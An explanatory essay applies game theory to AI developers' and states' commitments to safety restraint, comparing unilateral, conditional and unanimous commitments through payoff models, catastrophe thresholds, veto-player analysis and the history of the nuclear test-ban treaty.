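# Acting Alone or Waiting for Others: Unilateral and Conditional Commitments to AI Safety

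## Three ways to take a safety measure, and the games that describe them

Companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and so do the governments behind them. Many steps that would make these systems safer require giving up speed or revenue, which gives an advantage to any rival that skips them. Such steps are called restraint. Developers and states often say they would accept more restraint if their rivals did the same. To judge that offer, we need to ask how one party's best choice depends on what the others choose, which is the subject of game theory.

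Suppose a developer has scheduled its next training run, the long computation that produces a new model, but its security and safety staff want more time before the run begins. The developer has to decide whether to wait.

An AI developer could postpone a training run whatever anyone else does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in November 2026, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). A unilateral commitment is a public promise of restraint that holds regardless of what rivals do.

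Or it could promise to postpone if its rivals postpone too. This kind of conditional commitment takes effect only when named others, or enough others, do the same. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives an example. If there were reliable ways to check on rivals, the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier (the most capable models of the day) verifiably did so. This expectation is weaker than a promise, but its condition is clear. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, Anthropic's reason was that one company's pause would achieve little while other well-funded laboratories raced on.

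The third way is collective approval, in which the parties take a measure only if all of them, or a set share of them, consent. Anthropic also came close to this view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. This claim about what would work becomes a rule of collective approval once a developer treats it as a reason to wait for that agreement before acting.

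A conditional commitment differs from collective approval in that it can take effect even if some developers refuse. Suppose one of five developers promises to delay if any two others do. Three may then delay while two carry on. If all five must agree first, none delays if one refuses. The difference shrinks as the condition becomes more demanding. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say, if he believed it, that an indefinite pause would be desirable "if and only if it included all relevant parties". A promise with that condition gives every relevant party a veto, much as a unanimous vote requirement would.

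### The parties and the measures

Only a few parties matter. The leading American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. China has its own developers, and each government can speed up, restrict or ignore the companies on its territory. Other states take part as regulators and as members of any international agreement.

The measures differ a good deal in how much a developer has to give up. A developer can delay training, withhold a finished model, or give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. It can also move engineers from building models to securing them, as Anthropic did, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More ambitious proposals would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's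 pause of training and evaluation in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost".

One party may take different measures in different ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates a three-step plan. Companies would admit embedded evaluators; democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development; and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps need the consent of others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would follow Anthropic on evaluators and that it need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, the Associated Press reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

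States face the same choice on a larger scale. A government can regulate its own developers first, or wait until other governments are ready to regulate theirs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. Its later *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it might be good to start with domestic regulation.

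### Promises that wait for a rival and promises that wait for a model

Many published safety policies contain capability-triggered commitments, which depend on what a developer's model can do rather than on what rivals do. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls these if-then commitments and gives their general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary.

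The primer's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

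That promise does not depend on what rivals do. Once tests show that the model has the dangerous ability, the developer is bound even if every competitor races ahead, so strategically the promise is a unilateral commitment that starts later. It appeals partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still sign it. Those who expect such models soon also expect the safeguards soon, and those who expect them later give up little beyond the cost of testing.

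A promise conditional on a rival's behavior gives the rival some control over the outcome. If one developer will delay only when its competitor delays, the competitor knows that if it races, the first developer won't delay either. Such a promise also requires evidence about the rival. A developer can test its own model, but it has to learn about a rival's training run from outside, and the rival may have reasons to hide it.

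The two kinds of condition can be combined. OpenAI proposes that progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require proof of adequate safeguards, and that the standards should be shared so that cautious developers do not fall behind. A model's capabilities trigger the requirement, and the scheme's protection against competitive loss depends on other developers adopting it.

### Four payoffs

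Reduce the decision about the training run to two developers. Each either holds back or races, meaning that it develops at full speed. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one party, and it covers everything that party cares about: revenue, prestige, security, the chance of a disaster that would strike it too. From one developer's side there are four:

- R, joint restraint: both hold back.
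- S, restraint alone: it holds back and the rival races.
- T, racing alone: it races and the rival holds back.
- P, joint racing: both race.

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, which are the traditional names for the payoffs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, also uses these names. In the table below, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

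| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **Developer races** | T, S | P, P |

A best reply is the choice that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the others do. To find it, the developer reads down a column, comparing R with T if the rival holds back and S with P if the rival races. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own, so in this table it is a cell where both developers are making their best reply. An equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good for anyone.

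Each of the two comparisons can go either way, which produces four basic games. (The table leaves out equilibria in which the parties choose at random.)

| Game | Usual order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
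| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Hold back | One races, the other holds back |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

The LessWrong essay illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that builds alone can take 2 from the other. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each loses 1. Each state does better by building, whether the other abstains (1 rather than 0) or builds (−1 rather than −2). Both therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had.

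The game changes if the two states already own the weapons and are deciding whether to use them. Each can retaliate after an attack, but a first strike weakens the victim's retaliation. In the essay's figures, both states get 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both do. If only one strikes, it gets −2 and its victim gets −5. Each state therefore does best by matching the other's choice. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both states prefer the peaceful equilibrium, and only doubt about what the other will do keeps them from it.

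If a first strike could not weaken the retaliation, neither state would gain by striking, whatever the other did, and the game would be harmony. The same two states with the same weapons can therefore be in different games, depending only on how well their missiles survive an attack.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Two developers would be playing Chicken if two rushed training runs were so dangerous that each developer would rather fall behind than have both runs go ahead. They would agree that at least one of them should slow down, but each would want it to be the other.

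An agreement has nothing to offer in what game theorists call deadlock, where a party would race whatever the other did and prefers joint racing to joint restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both parties prefer joint restraint. According to the LessWrong essay, a race can be a deadlock for the side favoured to win and a different game for its opponent. The game can also vary with the safety measure. Better security for model weights protects a company's own property, so it may well be worthwhile whatever rivals do, but a long delay is much less likely to be.

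### Which game, and why it matters

Commentators disagree about which of these games describes AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) chooses the prisoner's dilemma because no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Root (2026) also begins from a prisoner's dilemma in analysing the contest between the United States and China (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*). Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead see a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, and the LessWrong essay reaches the same conclusion for races that are dangerous enough. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues more cautiously that racing is not always the dominant strategy (the better choice whatever the other side does). It leaves open whether the conditions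 for a self-interested moratorium hold today.

The observation that a developer is worse off braking alone does not show which game developers are in, because it means only that S is worse than P, which is true of both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports a similar argument from a petition by employees of the leading laboratories, that no single company or country can slow things down alone. That argument also fits both games. A developer that expects everyone to race behaves the same way in either game, so telling them apart requires knowing what it would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back.

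The answer affects whether requiring everyone's approval before taking a safety measure leads to inaction, and whether one party's public willingness to act alone changes what the others have reason to do.

The effect of requiring unanimous approval depends on what developers would do without the rule. In a prisoner's dilemma no developer would delay alone, so the rule prevents nothing. It may even help, since a developer that consents knows it will not be delaying alone, provided the others keep their word. In harmony every developer would delay anyway, so the rule can only hinder them. In chicken one of the two would probably delay in the end, but if the rule binds and one refuses, both race, which is the outcome each likes least. In the assurance game a developer that trusts its rivals would delay without asking, but the rule makes it wait for the least trusting developer to agree. If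 even one party is in deadlock, it will refuse, and the unanimity rule then blocks the delay for everyone.

Willingness to act alone depends on whether R or T is larger, because that determines how a rival responds to restraint it can count on. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival races anyway. In chicken, a firm promise to hold back hurts whoever makes it, because the rival then knows it can race safely. In an assurance game, the same promise makes restraint the rival's best reply, provided the rival believes it. In harmony, restraint is the rival's best reply even without a promise.

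The games above treat the payoffs as fixed, but Amodei argues for going first largely on the grounds that doing so changes them. He argues that job candidates, and sometimes customers and the press, reward a company for responsible practices, and that competitors then take an interest in those practices too. If he is right, one developer's restraint lowers what a rival gains by racing alone. If T falls below R while S stays below P, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

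## When holding back is in each party's own interest

If a developer can count on its rival to hold back, it gains by holding back too only if joint restraint (R) is better for it than racing alone (T). In a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every kind of mental work, which is better depends mainly on how likely the builder is to lose control of its system. The August 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* expresses this as a short calculation.

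### The catastrophe threshold

Two sides each choose whether to build. A side that builds alone always finishes first. If it keeps control of its system it gets W, and the other side, now at its mercy, gets L, which is negative. If it loses control, both sides get D, the payoff from catastrophe, which is far worse. The chance of that is q. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. The four payoffs are then:

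- R (joint restraint) = 0
- T (racing alone) = (1 − q)W + qD
- S (restraint alone) = (1 − q)L + qD
- P (joint racing) = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

Joint restraint is an equilibrium when T < 0, that is, when (1 − q)W + qD < 0. Solving for q gives q > W/(W − D).

Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. The threshold probability of catastrophe is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the probability is lower than that, a lone builder expects to gain, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes an assurance game above 10%, because a lone builder then expects to lose even with no competitor.

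The threshold falls as catastrophe gets worse relative to the prize. It is 1% when D is −99 and 50% when catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. L does not appear in the formula, so fear of losing, however strong, cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The essay assumes that losing is as far below zero as winning is above it. If losing costs only half as much as winning brings (L = −0.5), both sides prefer joint racing to joint restraint when q is below about 2.7%, which makes the game deadlock. The essay also assumes that the loser's system can do no harm. Its author relaxes this assumption in the comments and finds that the game can become harmony, in which each side would hold back even against a racing rival. A simple calculation with the figures above, assuming that each builder adds its own independent risk q, puts this change at q = 1/9, or about 11%. Because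 that is barely above the 10% threshold, it matters a great deal whether a second racer adds danger or only competes to cause the same accident.

### How sure of its rival a party must be

Under the essay's main assumptions, joint restraint is never the only equilibrium, because racing is always the best reply to racing. If the rival builds, the chance of catastrophe is q whether or not one builds as well, so the term qD is the same in S and P and cancels out. The only remaining difference is that building improves one's chance of winning, which favors building for any q below 1.

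The required confidence is the lowest probability of a rival's restraint at which one's own restraint is the better choice. The essay does not calculate it, but its figures are enough to do so. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back pays pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing pays pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when p is larger than

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, P − S equals 1 − q, and R − T equals 10q − 1. The required confidence is therefore (1 − q)/(9q).

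| Chance of catastrophe (q) | T | P | S | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 12% | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Assurance game | 81% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Assurance game | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Assurance game | 11% |

Suppose two developers both put q at 12%, and each thinks the other is 75% likely to hold back. Each expects a payoff of −0.49 from holding back and −0.42 from racing, so both race. Each ends up with −1.08, when both would have had 0 if they had held back. Neither wanted the race or misjudged the danger, but holding back would have been the better choice only if each had thought the other at least 81% likely to do the same.

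The problem is also self-reinforcing. A developer that is willing to hold back must consider whether its rival is confident enough to do the same, and the rival's confidence depends on what it expects the first developer to do. Doubt at any point in this chain gives a developer a reason to race.

This makes the essay's practical conclusion look a little too hopeful. It concludes that cooperation should be possible by the developers' own estimates, since Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more and Altman has called it "not zero". But if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a q of 10% is exactly on the threshold, where the required confidence is 100%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the required confidence at the same q is only 9%. Much therefore depends on how bad the people in charge think a catastrophe would be, which they seldom quantify.

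Katzke and Futerman reach their "trust dilemma" differently. They start from the beliefs that usually motivate a race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both are true, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to fight before it does. Racing then carries a risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control, and both count towards q in the model.

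In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the catastrophe term dropping out. In his model, one of two rivals will deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all human mental work, and each must decide whether to be first. A failure ruins both equally, so the size of the ruin doesn't affect the decision to go first.

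Suppose that the winner takes everything, deployment costs 1, ruin costs each side 100, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. Under Tan's formulas, going first is rational once the prize is worth more than about 1.1, but the leader can expect a net loss unless it is worth more than about 12.2. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". It widens as ruin gets worse, because only the upper figure rises.

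The result holds only if the rival will deploy even when a party holds back. Tan explicitly takes the opponent's acceleration as the default, and contrasts his model with others in which the players can still choose whether to race. His calculation therefore does not cover what a party should do when its rival might stop.

### Earlier models, and a moratorium between states

Formal work on the problem goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks counts for more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger can also rise when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is just behind has a clear reason to cut corners.

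Later authors looked more closely at how the catastrophe compares with the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. One of the two is certain to reach AGI, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost.

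The outcome depends on how much a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second, and that a country on the normal program has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 3. If the shared harm from acceleration is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 3, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium, but joint acceleration remains one.

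The RAND paper also models a race that lasts many rounds, with both countries earning money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If the cautious program earns more in the meantime, joint restraint can be stable even where the final prize alone would have made both countries accelerate. Root likewise finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The fullest treatment of a deliberate halt is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026 that has not undergone peer review. Two states each either race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. Four variables describe the situation:

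- The capability gap is the lead of the frontrunner over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is in multiples of the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1, which Armstrong and colleagues did not allow.
- Technological uncertainty reflects how far anyone can be sure that a given effort will produce superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint does for a state's chance of winning.

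The authors derive two thresholds for each state. Above the lower one, the state does best to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Write A for the winner's advantage, s for the probability that a racer's system is safe (0.85), r for the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B for (1 − s) divided by the technological uncertainty. Then:

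- pausing is the best reply to a pause if C ≥ [A/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × r − 1
- pausing is the best reply to racing if C ≥ [sA/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

The authors present their results as diagrams. For two equally capable states (r = 0.5), their formulas give these values:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pause even if the rival races, when C is above |
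|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which the paper calls the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The other two rows show the paper's main comparisons, in which a smaller winner's advantage and greater technological uncertainty each make pausing rational even when a catastrophe would be less bad.

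An unequal race can instead give the frontrunner a reason to pause alone. Racing against a state that pauses is worth as much as 0.15 of extra capability. If the frontrunner's lead is twice that, and the other values are those of the first row, the frontrunner does best to pause at any positive C, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. The paper calls this world Subversion.

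Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is currently limited but growing. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government considers a catastrophe worse, by the margins in the table, than losing the race.

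In the model, a "pause" means developing with maximum safety, and one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence. A ban that nobody expected to end would have different payoffs. The model also makes other simplifications, which its authors acknowledge. It has only two players, and they expect that adding more would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational. It also lets each state choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a dynamic model.

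### When the parties disagree about the danger

All these calculations are less reassuring when the parties disagree about q, because one optimistic party is enough to undo the good equilibrium for both. With the essay's figures, if one developer puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the optimist expects to gain 0.5 by racing alone, so it races whatever its rival does. The pessimist foresees this and estimates that it will get −2.6 if it holds back and −1.8 if it races too, so it joins a race that it considers very dangerous.

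AI researchers seem split over whether the risk of catastrophe is high enough to make holding back in each party's own interest. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the critical value is about 10%. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. However, the surveys did not ask about the risk to a particular builder in a particular race, and researchers do not decide for their companies.

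The usual reply is that the parties need not agree on the probability of catastrophe. Each party's estimate only has to exceed its own threshold, which is 1% for a party that thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good. Evidence can also bring the parties' views closer together. According to the RAND paper, the incentives will keep favoring acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

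Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race when a developer thinks it would build more safely than its rival. Tan shows that such a developer has an extra motive to deploy first, which he calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of safety the developer assigns to the two systems. If the loss from ruin is 100 and a developer rates its own system 90% safe and its rival's 85%, the premium is 5. If deployment costs 1, the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy, so a developer that could rely on its rival to wait would not have this extra motive.

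### When the decision-maker bears only part of the loss

W and D are the stakes as the decision-maker sees them, but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. On the essay's figures, a lone builder that succeeds gains 1 and the other side loses 1, so their combined payoff doesn't change. If the builder fails, the two sides lose 18 between them. Joint restraint is therefore better for the two sides combined at any q above zero, though each side finds racing unattractive for itself only when q is above 10%. These figures also leave out the harm to everyone outside the race.

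Personal motives may push the threshold higher still. One commenter on the essay pointed out that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who values that as much as they fear a catastrophe has a threshold of 50%.

Holding back can be in decision-makers' own interest partly because they would be among the victims of a disaster. Limited liability may cap what a company's shareholders can lose, but it won't protect the company's executives from a disaster that kills everyone. Their private D is therefore large, though still smaller than society's.

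Tan would change the payoffs instead. A developer would have to deposit capital before deployment and would lose it by deploying without independent safety certification, even if no harm followed. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin to one party, which he admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still make early deployment less attractive, as would an agreement to share the winnings. If the two rivals split them equally, neither would gain by being first. The objection still holds without such rules, because each party's own interest then leads it to accept more risk than the two would accept together.

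### When a secret defector could win everything

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because "breakout" is too easy. A party that fell months behind might never catch up, so each would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence offers no guide, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and a country attacked with them can fire back. He argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and that the loser could not retaliate. In Ash's view, deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well over 50%.

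*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, which quotes both men, answers the point about the payoffs. Its model assumes that a lone builder is certain to win and faces no retaliation. If q is above the threshold, breaking out is still a bad bet, because the defector is likely enough to destroy itself along with everyone else. Ash's 50% is correct only for someone who thinks the harm of a catastrophe would be no greater than the benefit of winning.

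Fear of breakout still matters, however, because L affects the required confidence even though it has no effect on the threshold. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, and q is 20%, the required confidence rises from 44% to 62%. A party that thinks losing would be disastrous needs much better evidence that its rival is holding back, which is why verification matters so much.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, goes further and treats racing as the dominant strategy in AI development. It argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were, partly because more parties can enter the field and economic and military motives coincide. These are good reasons to expect that restraint will be hard to enforce, but they don't establish that a party would race even if it were sure its rivals would hold back.

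### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the models so far, the parties know the odds they face. Developers may instead believe that some level of capability is catastrophic without knowing which level. Climate negotiators have a similar problem with tipping points, and economists have studied it in laboratory experiments.

In a hypothetical assurance game, ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 20. Cutting one unit costs a country 1. If nine countries have cut 10 units each, the tenth will cut the last 10, because spending 10 saves it 20.

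Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Within that range, each extra unit of cuts lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth 2 to the ten countries together but only 0.2 to the country that makes the cut, at a cost of 1. No country makes it, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, if the range were 20 units wide, each unit would lower the chance of disaster by five points, and the benefit to the country making the cut would exactly equal its cost. If the range were any narrower, each country would gain by helping to reach its safe upper end.

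Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with experiments in which each member of a group could pay into a common effort from a personal fund, and everyone took a heavy loss if the total fell short of a threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that fear of a known threshold made it "virtually assured" that groups would act together to avoid it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain where the threshold was.

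Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied how uncertain the threshold was and found that behavior changed sharply around the point the theory predicted. In these and similar experiments, groups that knew the threshold proposed, pledged and paid similar amounts, while groups that were uncertain of it pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

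*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this literature, notes that players cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, although usually not enough to avoid the disaster.

The players in these experiments risked modest sums, and nobody could win a race by holding out, but the mechanism applies quite directly to AI. A developer considering one more training run knows that this run will probably not be the one that crosses the line, and that its own restraint removes only part of the total risk. If it cannot place the line even within a wide range, it has little reason of its own to stop.

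Some kinds of uncertainty encourage restraint. Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether a sprint would succeed makes pausing more attractive, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safer when they know less about each other. The harmful kind is uncertainty about where the danger starts. Better tests of dangerous capabilities could reduce it, but the experiments suggest that behavior may change very little until this uncertainty falls below a certain level.

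## What happens when everyone must approve

Suppose several developers would all be better off if they all held back, but their agreement to do so takes effect only if every one of them consents. If each consents independently with probability p, the chance that all n consent is pⁿ. Ten developers that are each 90% likely to consent will all do so only 35% of the time, and six that are each 80% likely will all do so 26% of the time. For the ten to have even odds of reaching agreement, each would have to be about 93% likely to consent.

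These figures are probably too pessimistic. Developers read the same research and see the same accidents, so their views tend to move together. Suppose the shared evidence is alarming half the time, making each of six developers 98% likely to agree, and reassuring the other half, making each 62% likely to agree. Each is still 80% likely to agree on average, but the chance that all six agree rises from 26% to 47%. If they always came to the same view, it would be 80%.

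A unanimity rule can also make it easier for parties to agree, because no party risks holding back alone. Each only has to prefer joint restraint to joint racing. In the earlier example, two developers put the chance of catastrophe at 12%, and each had to be 81% sure the other would hold back too before doing so itself. Neither needs that confidence to sign an agreement that binds them both, as long as each can check that the other complies.

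A party may still refuse because it prefers to race, judges the danger differently, or hopes to get something in return for its consent. Holding out for concessions can prevent an agreement that every party wants.

### What a veto is worth

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, asked which voting rule people would choose before they knew which side of future votes they would be on. They weighed the harm a group's decisions can do to some of its members against the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The harm falls as the rule requires more members to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity because any member can block a decision that would harm them. The time and effort rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. The best rule minimizes the two combined, and may differ between kinds of decisions.

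Unanimity protects members only from the group's own decisions. A developer can use its veto to block a delay it doesn't want, but not to stop a rival from training an unsafe model in the meantime. Buchanan and Tullock account for this by including the bargains that people fail to strike in the cost of reaching decisions. With those included, they think the cost might approach infinity in a large group.

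The cost rises so steeply because every party can withhold an approval that all the others need. Suppose a joint delay is worth 10 to each of five developers. One can pretend to be unwilling and demand nearly 40, which is what the other four stand to gain in total. If two do this, their demands total nearly 80, although the whole delay is worth only 50. The delay may then fail even though all five wanted it.

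This tactic is much less effective when the others can go ahead without the holdout. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where a property owner can get an exception to the zoning rules unless 20% of the neighboring owners object. They argue that getting consent from 80% is much easier than getting it from everyone, because one stubborn neighbor can no longer block the change. Similarly, if ten developers are each 90% likely to agree, there is a 93% chance that at least eight will.

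The same chapter suggests that breaking one large bargain into many small ones can also weaken holdouts. Two traders who exchange a few goods at a time have less to gain from stubbornness at each step. Developers could likewise agree to a one-month delay and then decide whether to renew it, instead of bargaining once over a year-long delay. But every renewal gives each party another chance to refuse.

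The groups that most want a veto are often the ones that find it hardest to reach agreement under one. Members who distrust each other fear what a majority might do to them, so they insist on near-unanimity, but they also bargain harder because they know less about what the others would accept. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such groups should decide fewer things collectively. That advice is hard to follow when the danger is shared, as it is for the American and Chinese governments if either could lose control of a powerful AI system.

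Even if the parties agree, they may agree to very little. Suppose the longest delay each developer would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve months. If everyone must approve, the least willing developer sets the length. The agreed delay then averages two months with five developers and about five weeks with ten, although the typical developer would have accepted six months. The loss is smaller if the more willing developers treat the agreement as a minimum and delay longer on their own, and larger if they treat it as all that anyone can ask of them.

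Side payments can win over a party that would really lose from a measure. Suppose four developers gain 10 each from a delay and the fifth loses 15. The fifth would refuse, but if the other four pay it 4 each, all five come out ahead. If the fifth would lose 45, the others would not be willing to pay enough, because the delay would leave the five worse off in total. *The Rule of Unanimity*, also from Buchanan and Tullock's book, argues more generally that, if bargaining costs nothing, a measure passes the test of unanimity exactly when the gainers could compensate the losers. In practice, the prospect of payment gives every party a reason to exaggerate its losses. The test also ignores anyone outside the negotiation, including most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm.

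The number of vetoes over an agreement can differ from the number of parties negotiating it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A single government may have several veto players, such as a president, a legislature and coalition partners. In his later book, *Veto Players*, he argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players grow more numerous, further apart in their views, or more united internally, since a united veto player has fewer dissenters to win over.

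How far apart the parties' positions are can matter more than how many parties there are. If the longest delays five developers would accept range from one month to nine, adding a sixth that would accept up to five months doesn't make agreement any harder, because it would accept any delay that the least willing of the five would. But if the sixth would accept no delay, the group can't agree on one. Multiplying probabilities misses this difference because it treats every additional party as equally likely to refuse.

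### Consensus and the nuclear test ban

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that meets in Geneva, works by consensus, so any member can stop it from starting negotiations or adopting a text. It still completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under this rule in 1992. In August 1996, however, India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Australia took the same text to the United Nations General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it the following month by 158 votes to 3.

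The treaty contained another veto. It can enter into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, have ratified it. Even if each state independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 41%. At the end of 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification that November. The treaty was still not in force in 2025, although 178 states had ratified it.

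The American case shows how one party can contain several veto players. President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but ratification required two-thirds of the Senate, which voted it down in 1999. Another weakness of the rule is that parties that have already agreed can change their minds while the last ones hesitate, as Russia's withdrawal shows.

The 44-state requirement was defensible. A country that gives up testing has good reason to care whether a nuclear-armed neighbor does the same, and a treaty without India, Pakistan or Israel would have left out states whose weapons programs most worried their neighbors. But the requirement stops the willing states from using the whole treaty among themselves. For example, they cannot demand on-site inspections, which are available only once the treaty is in force.

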